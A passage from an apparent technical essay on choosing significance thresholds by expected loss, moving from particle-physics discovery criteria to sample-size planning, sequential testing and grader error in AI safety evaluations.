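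However, a single experiment can test the assumptions behind the calculation. Blennow and colleagues assumed that JUNO would start in 2019 with 36 gigawatts of reactor power. JUNO started taking data for this analysis in August 2025 with 26.6 gigawatts, so the exposure planned for six years will take about eight. The measured energy resolution is roughly 3.5% for calibration gamma rays of about 1 MeV. The antineutrino signal comes from positrons, for which the resolution differs somewhat. If it is also near 3.5%, the relevant forecast is closer to 0.88 than to 0.95.

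## Adding prior odds and the costs of each error

Most searches are less evenly balanced than the choice between the two neutrino orderings. Hardly any physicists expected neutrinos to travel faster than light, and wrongly announcing that they do would be more embarrassing than confirming a real effect a few years late. The probability of a correct decision doesn't account for how plausible each hypothesis is or how serious each error would be. Both are easy to add to the formula, but their values are often hard to estimate.

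### Expected loss

Let π be the probability, before the test, that the effect exists. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a real effect and C_false the cost of a false alarm, each compared with making the right decision in the same situation. Then

expected loss = π × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × C_false.

With even odds and both costs equal to one, the expected cost is the average of the two error rates, or one minus the probability of a correct decision. The original criterion is the special case in which the two errors carry equal weight. This can also happen when unequal odds and unequal costs cancel out. If the effect has a 10% chance of existing and a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the original criterion still ranks tests correctly.

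The best cut-off follows from looking at one possible result at a time. Suppose a result has probability p₁ if the effect exists and p₀ if it does not. Reporting the effect after this result adds (1 − π) × C_false × p₀ to the expected loss, and not reporting it adds π × C_miss × p₁. Reporting is cheaper when the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ exceeds

K = (prior odds against the effect) × (C_false / C_miss).

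For a counting search, this means reporting a signal when the count exceeds (n_s + ln K) / ln(1 + n_s/n_b). Setting K to one gives the original formula. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best rules are cut-offs on the likelihood ratio, and K sets the cut-off.

According to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley were the first to propose minimising a weighted average of the two error rates, in the early 1960s. Their argument can be shown on a graph where each test is a point with its two error rates as coordinates. Someone who is indifferent between two tests should also be indifferent to choosing between them by a coin toss. The coin toss has error rates halfway between those of the two tests, so tests of equal merit lie on a straight line. Savage and Lindley showed that these lines must also be parallel, which means that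 the planner trades one error against the other at a constant rate, whereas a fixed limit on false alarms implies no such rate.

### Reading the five-sigma rule backwards

Few physicists could name a value of K. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) suggests, as one option, inferring the weights from a carefully designed experiment. If that experiment's threshold was well chosen, it must be the best threshold for some value of K.

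Search A, with a background of 1 and a signal of 8, needs 10 events for five sigma. Its likelihood ratio for n events is 9ⁿe^(−8), which is about 130,000 for nine events and 1.2 million for ten. Requiring ten or more events is optimal only if K lies between those two numbers. If the two errors were equally costly, the odds against the signal would have to be at least 130,000 to 1. If the odds were 100 to 1 against, a false discovery would have to be at least 1,300 times as costly as a missed one.

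The second reading is not absurd. A search that falls short of five sigma usually keeps running, so the cost of a miss is mostly delay, while a false discovery can occupy a whole field. But the implied K also depends on how much data the experiment collects:

| Amount of data | Background and signal | Events needed for five sigma | K for which this is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1 and 8 | 10 | 130,000 to 1.2 million |
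| 2 times | 2 and 16 | 13 | 32,000 to 290,000 |
| 4 times | 4 and 32 | 18 | 210 to 1,900 |
| 10 times | 10 and 80 | 30 | 1/12,000,000 to 1/1,300,000 |

Running the detector for longer does not change the prior odds that the particle exists or how bad a retraction would be, so K should stay the same. In the last row, the five-sigma rule makes sense only for someone who was already almost certain that the signal exists, or who considers a miss vastly worse than a false discovery. With 30 events, the experimenters would reject the background-only hypothesis, although that count is 1.3 million times as probable under it as with the signal.

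*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives a similar example, with 31 events observed where background predicts 10 and background plus signal predicts 100. The count is 5.3 sigma above background, yet it is 120 million times more likely under background alone than under background plus signal. Lyons concludes that the threshold should become stricter as data accumulate, but sees no obvious way to arrange this. Keeping K fixed makes the threshold stricter in this way when both hypotheses are fully specified. With K at one million, search A would need 10 events with the planned amount of data. With ten times the data it would need 43 events, an excess of more than 7.5 sigma.

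### What Lyons and Cousins make of five sigma

Lyons gives four arguments for the convention: past false discoveries, the many places searched, underestimated uncertainties, and the initial implausibility of some claims. Only the last, which Lyons calls a "subconscious Bayes' factor", belongs in K. Searching many places and underestimating uncertainties instead make the real false-alarm rate higher than the calculated one. If the systematic uncertainties dominate and are twice as large as the experimenters believe, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000.

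All of this varies so much between searches that Lyons considers one threshold for all of them far too blunt. Lyons proposes a graded set instead, meant to start a discussion. These are some of the entries:

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Places to look | Suggested sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top-quark production | None | Low | One | 3 |
| Neutrino oscillations | Medium | High | A range of two parameters | 4 |
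| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | A range of masses | 5 |
| Supersymmetry | Yes | Very high | Very many | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | None | High | Enormously many | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | One | More than 8 |

Theory predicted single top-quark production, and physicists already knew the top quark's mass, so failing to observe this process would have been surprising. Gravitational waves were also expected, but their signals can have many shapes and arrive at any time. The graded levels are more sensible than requiring five sigma for every search, but they are still numbers of sigmas, and the same number can correspond to very different values of K, as it did for search A.

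Cousins, in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, calls the universal rule "mythology" and doubts that experienced physicists apply it automatically. He says they informally weigh their prior belief, the measured size of the effect and the relative costs of the errors, although formal decision theory is "not visibly practiced" in the field. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. For results dominated by systematic uncertainty, Lyons reports Cousins's suggestion to calculate how much larger the uncertainty would have to be to reduce the result to five sigma, and then judge whether that is plausible.

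In *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, Cowan suggests that a chance fluctuation stops being a believable explanation at closer to three sigma, provided physicists have corrected for looking in many places. For search A, three sigma corresponds to six events, which is optimal for K between 20 and 180. That range seems reasonable for a mildly surprising particle.

### When the higher-scoring test is the wrong choice

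Prior odds and error costs can reverse the ranking of two tests. Suppose test X misses 2% of real effects and has a false-alarm rate of 20%, while test Y misses 12% and has a false-alarm rate of 4%. With even prior odds, the probability of a correct decision is 0.89 for X and 0.92 for Y.

Now suppose the effect has a 10% chance of existing and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, as it might if the effect is a dangerous capability in an AI model. Taking the cost of a false alarm as the unit, the expected losses are

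X: 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.38

Y: 0.1 × 0.12 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 1.24.

X is better by a factor of three. The planners don't need an exact cost ratio to see that X is better. With a 10% prior, X has the lower loss whenever a miss costs more than 14.4 times as much as a false alarm. At even odds the threshold is 1.6, and with a 1% prior it is about 160. People who disagree about whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad as a false alarm may still agree that it is more than 14.4 times as bad.

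### What a test is worth

These losses assume that the decision-maker follows the test's verdict. But following it may be worse than having no test:

| Prior | Cost of a miss | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Loss with no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

The last column assumes the lower-cost of two fixed policies, always acting as if the effect exists or never doing so. In the bottom row, always acting as if it exists costs 0.90, less than following Y. After a negative result from Y, the effect still has a 1.4% chance of existing. Since a miss costs 100, acting on that result has an expected cost of 1.4, which is more than the cost of a false alarm, so it is better to ignore the result. Following X is also worse than the fixed policy in the second row, because its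 false alarms do more harm than the misses it prevents would.

The value of information is how much a test reduces the expected loss when the decision-maker makes the best use of the result. It cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. In the bottom row, X is worth 0.52 and Y is worth nothing. A planner can compare these values directly with the cost of running each test, but cannot do the same with the probability of a correct decision. If X cost more than about half as much as a false alarm, it would be better to take the precaution without running the test.

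*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the definition of information's value in terms of expected money to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work. For risk-averse people, later authors used either the expected gain in utility or the most that the decision-maker should pay for the information. The paper advises against using the gain in utility when attitudes to risk are important. The sums above combine costs and probabilities without allowing for risk aversion, which is harder to defend when one of the costs is a catastrophe.

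### When one test is better for everybody

Some pairs of tests can be ranked without this kind of calculation. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, a question he credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Blackwell's theorem states that the first experiment is at least as good for every decision exactly when its results can be degraded into the second's by a random process that does not depend on which hypothesis is true.

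One direction follows from the argument about adding invented events to a cleaner search. The other is more surprising, because it means that if the second experiment can't be reproduced by degrading the first, some combination of prior and costs makes the second strictly better. Blackwell proved this for two hypotheses in 1951. After Sherman and Stein had covered experiments with finitely many outcomes, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a general proof.

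*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) uses a game to prove that if one experiment is never worse than a second in any decision problem, it can be degraded to match the second exactly. One player chooses how to degrade the first experiment, and the opponent chooses the losses that follow each result, trying to make the degraded version do worse than the second experiment. Because the first experiment is never worse, the first player can choose one way of degrading it that does no worse than the second experiment, whatever losses the opponent chooses. The degraded version's probabilities must then match the second experiment's exactly, since the opponent could exploit any difference.

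Neither X nor Y dominates the other by this test. Reducing Y's miss rate to 2% would require changing five out of six negative results to positive at random, which would raise its false-alarm rate to 84%, far above X's 20%. Reducing X's false-alarm rate to 4% would require changing four out of five positive results to negative at random, which would raise its miss rate to 80%. Blackwell's 1951 paper has a quick check for tests with two outcomes. One test dominates only if each of its results shifts the probability of the effect at least as far as the same result from the other test. Starting from even odds, a positive result raises the probability to 83% with X and 96% with Y, while a negative result lowers it to 2% with X and 11% with Y. Because a negative result is stronger evidence from X and a positive result is stronger evidence from Y, the choice between them depends on the prior odds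 and the cost of each error.

Blackwell also gives a case in which one experiment is better for every prior and every set of costs. Suppose 5% of a population carry a gene variant and 30% have a disease. Researchers want to know whether the two are independent, so that 1.5% of people have both, or associated, so that 3% do. If they sample carriers, they will find the disease in either 30% or 60% of them. If they sample patients, they will find the variant in either 5% or 10%. Sampling carriers is better because its results can be used to simulate those from sampling patients. Keeping each positive result with a probability of one sixth, and counting the rest as negative, turns 30% and 60% into 5% and 10%. Blackwell shows that sampling the rarest group is always best in problems of this kind.

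Such cases are fairly rare. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding", and it becomes more demanding with three hypotheses. Suppose an effect may be absent, weak or strong, and a test reports an effect with probability 0, 50% or 100% respectively. Following an example of Blackwell's, we can compare this test with a nearly useless one whose probabilities are 49%, 50% and 52%. The first test does not dominate even this one. In any degraded version of the first test, the probability of reporting an effect when it is weak is exactly midway between the other two probabilities. The midpoint of 49% and 52% is 50.5%, but the second test's probability is 50%. If absent and strong effects are equally likely, the first test gives no information about whether the effect is weak, while the second gives a tiny amount.

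Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of experiments unranked, so planners usually need a single number. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, argues that this number must respect Blackwell's order where it applies. Otherwise, it could rank experiment A above experiment B even though anyone could produce A's results by degrading B's. The probability of a correct decision meets this requirement, as does the expected loss for any prior and error costs, as long as the decision-maker uses the best rule. The median significance does not, because it can fall when an experiment collects more data.

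### Information without a decision

A scientist may want to learn something without having a particular decision in mind. For this purpose, Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed measuring the average number of bits by which an experiment's result reduces the scientist's uncertainty. Lindley derived the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

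Lindley's measure depends on the prior but not on how bad each error is. At even odds, X provides an average of 0.54 bits and Y provides 0.61. With a 10% prior, the initial uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, of which X removes an average of 0.19 and Y removes 0.27. With a 90% prior, X provides more than Y, 0.26 bits compared with 0.23. If the prior is 10% and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, Y still provides more information than X but is worth nothing to the decision-maker, because no result from Y would change the decision.

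The case for Lindley's measure is that scientists often can't assign costs to errors. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, acknowledges that they seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. He shows that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the decision is which probabilities to report and the utility satisfies a reasonable constraint. This approach suits a measurement that many people will use for unforeseeable purposes much better than it suits a yes-or-no decision with known stakes.

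### When the size of the effect is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the size of the effect is known. Physicists often test background against a signal of unknown strength, and Cousins points out that the trade-off between the two errors is then not well defined. As the signal gets weaker, the power falls until it equals the false-alarm rate, so the miss rate depends on the unknown strength. One remedy is to average over the possible strengths, which requires a prior for them.

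In clinical trial design, a closely related average is called assurance. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, define it as a trial's power averaged over the prior distribution of the treatment effect. To calculate power alone, planners assume that the treatment works as well as they hope.

For example, suppose a trial has 90% power for the effect its planners expect, with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If their uncertainty about the effect is a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the expected effect, the assurance is only 75%. Doubling the number of patients raises the power to 99.6% but the assurance only to 85%. However large the trial, the assurance cannot exceed 98%, the prior probability that the treatment helps at all.

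Assurance is the chance of a positive outcome, so it does not count correct findings that a treatment does not work. If the prior allows for useless treatments, it also counts false alarms as successes. Assurance is therefore closer to the discovery probability than to the probability of a correct decision, and it is more useful to a sponsor who wants to know the chance of a positive trial than to a regulator.

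The same averaging applies to the expected loss, where the average miss rate replaces the miss rate for one assumed effect. In search A, the miss rate at the best cut-off is 2.1% for a signal of 8 events. If the signal is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 12 events, the average miss rate is 9.6%, and nearly all of that comes from the 4-event signal. With even odds and equal costs, the probability of a correct decision falls from 0.980 to 0.943.

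## Setting up an AI evaluation as a decision between two hypotheses

Physicists get the expected counts for signal and background from theory and simulation. No theory predicts how often a dangerous AI model would misbehave in a test, so evaluators who want to use the same calculation have to choose the misbehavior rate under each hypothesis themselves.

### From a release decision to a cut-off

Suppose a developer will either release a chatbot now or spend a month adding filters, depending on how often the chatbot answers adversarial prompts with harmful instructions. Evaluators should write down these two actions first, because they determine the consequences of each error. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, also tells evaluators to begin with the purpose of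 the test. But it doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it gives no rule for choosing an action based on a score.

The developer then states an acceptable rate of harmful responses, say 0.5%, at which it would want to release the model, and an unacceptable rate, say 1%, at which it would want the filters. A false alarm delays a model whose rate is acceptable, and a miss releases one whose rate is unacceptable. If the true rate lies between the two, the developer should be willing to take either action. If it isn't, the two rates are too far apart.

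The next step is to define an independent trial, which for a fixed benchmark is usually one prompt. In a red-team campaign, testers try to provoke the behaviour and adapt each prompt to the model's last answer, so the prompts are not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first campaign.

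One campaign can still inform the decision as well as many benchmark prompts. If it has a 90% chance of drawing out the behaviour from an unacceptable model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one, the probability of a correct decision is 0.90. A benchmark would need about 1,900 prompts to reach the same probability if the two models showed the behaviour at rates of 1% and 0.5%. If the campaign's chance with an acceptable model were 85%, the probability of a correct decision would fall to 0.525, barely better than a coin toss. Kaur uses such figures only as illustrations, since measuring the chance with an unacceptable model requires a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour.

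With n independent trials, the number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, which for rare behaviour is almost the same as a Poisson distribution. If p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ the unacceptable one, the highest count that still favours "acceptable" is

k_c = integer part of n ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) / ln(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))).

The evaluators fix this cut-off before the run and add up the binomial probabilities on either side of it, as in a counting search.

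### Benchmarks of 520 and 2,100 prompts

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. The largest test suite that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. The table gives exact results for benchmarks of these sizes, using illustrative rates, not measured ones. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes.

| Prompts | Acceptable and unacceptable rates | Report "unacceptable" at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Probability of a correct decision |
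|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.5% and 1% | 4 harmful responses | 26.4% | 23.7% | 0.750 |
| 2,100 | 0.5% and 1% | 16 | 6.8% | 11.0% | 0.911 |
| 520 | 0.05% and 0.1% | 1 | 22.9% | 59.4% | 0.588 |
| 2,100 | 0.05% and 0.1% | 2 | 28.3% | 37.9% | 0.669 |

The second row is nearly the same test as the physics example with 11 background events. The evaluators expect 10.5 harmful responses from an acceptable model and 21 from an unacceptable one, compared with 11 and 21.6 events in the physics example, which scored 0.909. When both rates are ten times lower, 2,100 prompts produce on average about one harmful response from an acceptable model and two from an unacceptable one, and the score falls to 0.67. Reaching 0.95 would take about 3,100 prompts at the higher pair of rates and about 31,500 at the lower pair.

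The probability of a correct decision depends on the gap between the two rates as well as the number of prompts. If the developer considers 0.1% acceptable and 1% unacceptable, the probability for the benchmark with 520 prompts is 0.94 instead of 0.75.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur concentrates on clean results, where a model gives no harmful responses. A model with harm rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of producing a clean result on n prompts, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. On AdvBench, this probability is only 0.5% at a harm rate of 1%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it is 59% on AdvBench and 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

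A clean result also shifts the odds that the model is unacceptable. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts would make it shift them by a given factor, when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one:

| Effect of a clean result | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False-certification probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
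| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the practical limit, and every entry in the last column exceeds it. For behaviour that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur chooses a row by applying the general loss rule, using the prior odds that the model is unacceptable and the ratio of the loss from releasing an unacceptable model to the loss from an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay needs the odds of an unacceptable model to fall by a factor of 100. At a 1% harm rate, that takes 915 prompts, which Kaur describes as "comfortably within reach".

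However, an acceptable model would hardly ever pass this test. At a harm rate of 0.5%, it would get through 915 prompts without a harmful response only 1% of the time. The regulator could save the effort and hold back every model, with almost the same expected loss. A larger benchmark helps because the same rule then tolerates some harmful responses:

| Prompts | Release with at most | Acceptable models released | Unacceptable models released |
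|---|---|---|---|
| 915 | 0 harmful responses | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2,100 | 8 | 28% | 0.11% |
| 5,000 | 29 | 82% | 0.09% |

Kaur's sample sizes are therefore the smallest at which a clean result would be convincing. A planner who also wants acceptable models to pass needs several times as many prompts, or an acceptable rate much further below the unacceptable one.

Requiring a clean result, with no harmful responses, can also make poor use of a benchmark. With 520 prompts, an acceptable rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate of 1%, a developer who releases only after a clean result almost never releases an unacceptable model but delays 93% of acceptable ones, so the probability of a correct decision is 0.53 instead of 0.75. Kaur points out that a single harmful response in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, since a model at 1% would typically give about five. If the rates are instead 0.05% and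 0.1%, a single harmful response is evidence for the higher rate.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics dates from 1983 and that the harm rates are assumptions, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. Kaur also notes that testers who adapt to the model might find rare behaviour with fewer trials than the table implies. Finding no harm in testing puts no upper bound on the harm rate in actual use unless the test prompts resemble those users will send. Kaur found AdvBench clearly different from a sample of ordinary chatbot queries but had no comparable collection of real attacks.

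### Comparing, bounding and deciding

Kaur also calculates the power of eight suites to detect that a new model is safer than an old one. Here the evaluators test both models, and the power is the probability that they detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
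| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model. With a harm rate of 8%, half of them reach it. The table compares sample sizes more than suites, because two of the suites do not measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

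Testing one model against a fixed limit has more power than comparing a new model with an old one, because the comparison requires evaluators to estimate the old model's rate too. Physicists similarly lose sensitivity when they estimate a background from a control sample. If the acceptable rate is 0.5% and the false-alarm rate may not exceed 5%, a test against the fixed limit detects a rate of 1% with 42% power using 520 prompts and 84% power using 2,100.

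Kaur's simulations draw the two models' results independently, which makes the comparison look harder than it has to be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, since models tend to find the same questions difficult. If the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, this pairing reduces the variance of the difference by about two thirds. Miller's paper helped bring sample-size planning into AI evaluation. Miller also advised that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example of detecting a difference of three percentage points. A three-point difference is a reasonable target for a mathematics test but far too coarse for a harm rate of 1%.

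Evaluators may instead want an upper bound on one model's harm rate, for example if the developer has promised to keep the rate below 1% and is not using the cut-off to choose between two actions. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, and if they produce three, it is about 1.5%. With three, the model is "acceptable" under the two-hypothesis rule, although the data do not exclude a rate of 1%. The verdict means only that a rate of 0.5% explains the count better than 1% does.

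The usual formula for the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed rate, so the error bar has zero width when no response is harmful. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against such bell-curve methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. When the behaviour is rare, these methods can fail on larger benchmarks too, because the number of harmful responses is still small. Exact binomial sums avoid the problem.

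### Concluding that a capability is absent

A model may still be able to carry out an attack after failing a series of attempts, although one success would show that it can. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi proposed a one-sided test for claims that a model lacks a capability. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least as often as some safety threshold. Evaluators may call the capability absent only if the results reject this hypothesis, so "absent" means that the model succeeds less often than the threshold.

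This reverses the usual roles of the hypotheses, as Bityukov and Krasnikov also did. A 5% significance level limits the miss rate, and the false-alarm rate depends on the number of trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little power at the thresholds implied by the policy claims made for them.

They also derive a sequential version with the same error limits, which saves up to 40% of the trials on average if the model lacks the capability. It builds on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. The evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop as soon as it clearly favours one hypothesis.

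For example, suppose a success rate of 1% is unacceptable, 0.1% is acceptable, and both error rates should be about 5% or lower. If the model never succeeds, the number of trials after which Wald's test ends, as given in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), is

ln((1 − false-alarm limit) / miss limit) / ln((1 − acceptable rate) / (1 − unacceptable rate)),

or 326 after rounding up. One success raises the number to 581, and two successes within the first 185 trials end the test with the opposite verdict. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 415 trials on average. A test of fixed size needs 628 trials for the same limits, so the sequential test saves about a third. The saving is only an average, and about 7% of runs would take longer than the fixed test.

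Stopping early requires a rule of this kind, because evaluators who repeatedly apply a fixed-size test and stop once they like the result will make more errors than they planned for. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that remain valid whenever the auditors stop, even if they use earlier results to choose what to try next. An audit can end in a pass, a failure or no conclusion, much like a search for a new particle.

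The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a tool called optstop that saves even more trials, but it is designed to control the precision of an estimate. It stops the evaluation when the estimated score is precise enough or no longer changes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports savings of 57% to 97% of planned trials in nine settings, for an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten repetitions of each. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the savings may be smaller for evaluations with fewer planned trials, and the tool needs more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The developer still has to choose a cut-off for the decision and calculate its error rates separately.

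### When prompts are not independent

Benchmarks often contain many variations of a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so ten variations of one template provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results.

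With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 2,100 prompts are equivalent to about 1,105 independent ones. At harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, this lowers the probability of a correct decision from 0.91 to about 0.84. With 25 prompts per template, the benchmark is equivalent to only about 620 independent prompts, and the probability falls to 0.77. Kaur calls the correction a first-order approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution. Under both methods, clustering makes clean results more likely for an unacceptable model.

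The effect can be much larger. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions that share a passage. The test was therefore as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent either. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not publish enough data to calculate the rate among all 1,640. Evaluators should therefore define the acceptable and unacceptable rates in the same unit as the trials.

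Repetition is still useful, because one response can misrepresent how a model usually handles a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. But more repetitions cannot make up for too few prompts. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, repeating every question any number of times removes at most two thirds of the variance.

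How much repetition helps also depends on what the score should represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the current statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as NIST AI 800-3. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions that could have been included. A release decision normally concerns generalized accuracy. Its error bars are wider because another selection of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

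Keller and colleagues propose a mixed model for generalized accuracy that estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. On three benchmarks and 22 leading AI systems, it often gave narrower error bars than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question, which helps planners decide whether to add prompts or repetitions. It would probably be less useful in tests for rare harms, because a handful of harmful responses provides little information about the difficulty of individual prompts.

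### Graded capabilities, missing thresholds and long lists

Many capabilities come in degrees. A model that completes nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack is much more dangerous than one that fails at the first step, but a yes-or-no count treats both as failures. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place capabilities on a scale of severity and use tests to estimate a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. They recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current estimate and tests of much more severe capabilities. A developer can still use the two-hypothesis calculation at each level where it would act differently, but a single score for the whole scale would not show which levels the tests can distinguish.

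Often nobody has agreed on a threshold either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract and that evaluators have to use substitutes. Because they cannot check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. It is not obvious what success rate on such a test would be acceptable. Planners can therefore calculate the probability of a correct decision for several pairs of rates, as physicists can for several ranges of background. They should also calculate how often the test would flag a model whose true rate lies between the two rates in a pair. With 2,100 prompts, the test would flag a model with a true rate of 0.75% about half the time, which the score of 0.91 does not reflect.

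Testing many capabilities at once raises the chance of at least one error. Suppose evaluators test ten kinds of harm separately, with 2,100 prompts each and the cut-off of 16. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% in every category would have about a 50% chance of failing at least one test, if the results are independent.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt it, along with a related method by Simes, to claims that several capabilities are absent. With ten capabilities, the miss rate of each test would have to stay below 0.5% instead of 5%. For a 1% threshold, this raises the required number of trials without a success from 299 to 528.

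*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on experiments testing whether AI helps people cause harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because their null hypotheses differ. In those experiments, the null hypothesis is that the AI provides no additional help, so a stricter test produces more misses. When the null hypothesis is that the capability is present, a stricter test produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Evaluators should therefore check which error a correction limits before applying it.

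## Estimating the false-alarm and miss rates of an AI evaluation

The benchmark scores so far assume that the grader makes no mistakes, and that an unacceptable model misbehaves in the test as often as the planners expect. Physicists can check similar assumptions by simulating their background or measuring it in a control sample. Evaluators can roughly estimate the grader's error rates from human labels on a sample of responses, and the whole evaluation's error rates by running it on control models, whose behaviour they already know.

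### Grader mistakes as background

In large evaluations, the grader is usually another language model. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses it leaves unflagged. To measure both, evaluators ask people to label a sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, then count how often the grader agrees with those labels, separately for harmful and harmless responses.

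*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, gives the full counts for 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they considered safe, so its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 86.3%. It agreed with people on 90.8% of the responses.

This grader is far too inaccurate for rare harms. On the benchmark of 2,100 prompts, with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 285 harmless responses, with a typical fluctuation of 16. Models at the two harm rates would differ by only 9 flags. False flags act like background events in a counting search. The probability of a correct decision is 0.91 with a perfect grader, and the table gives approximate values for graders that catch every harmful response but also flag some harmless ones.

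| Harmless responses flagged | Flag rate known exactly | Flag rate estimated from 314 harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 13.7% | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The last column is lower because the evaluators have to estimate the background from a small labelled sample.

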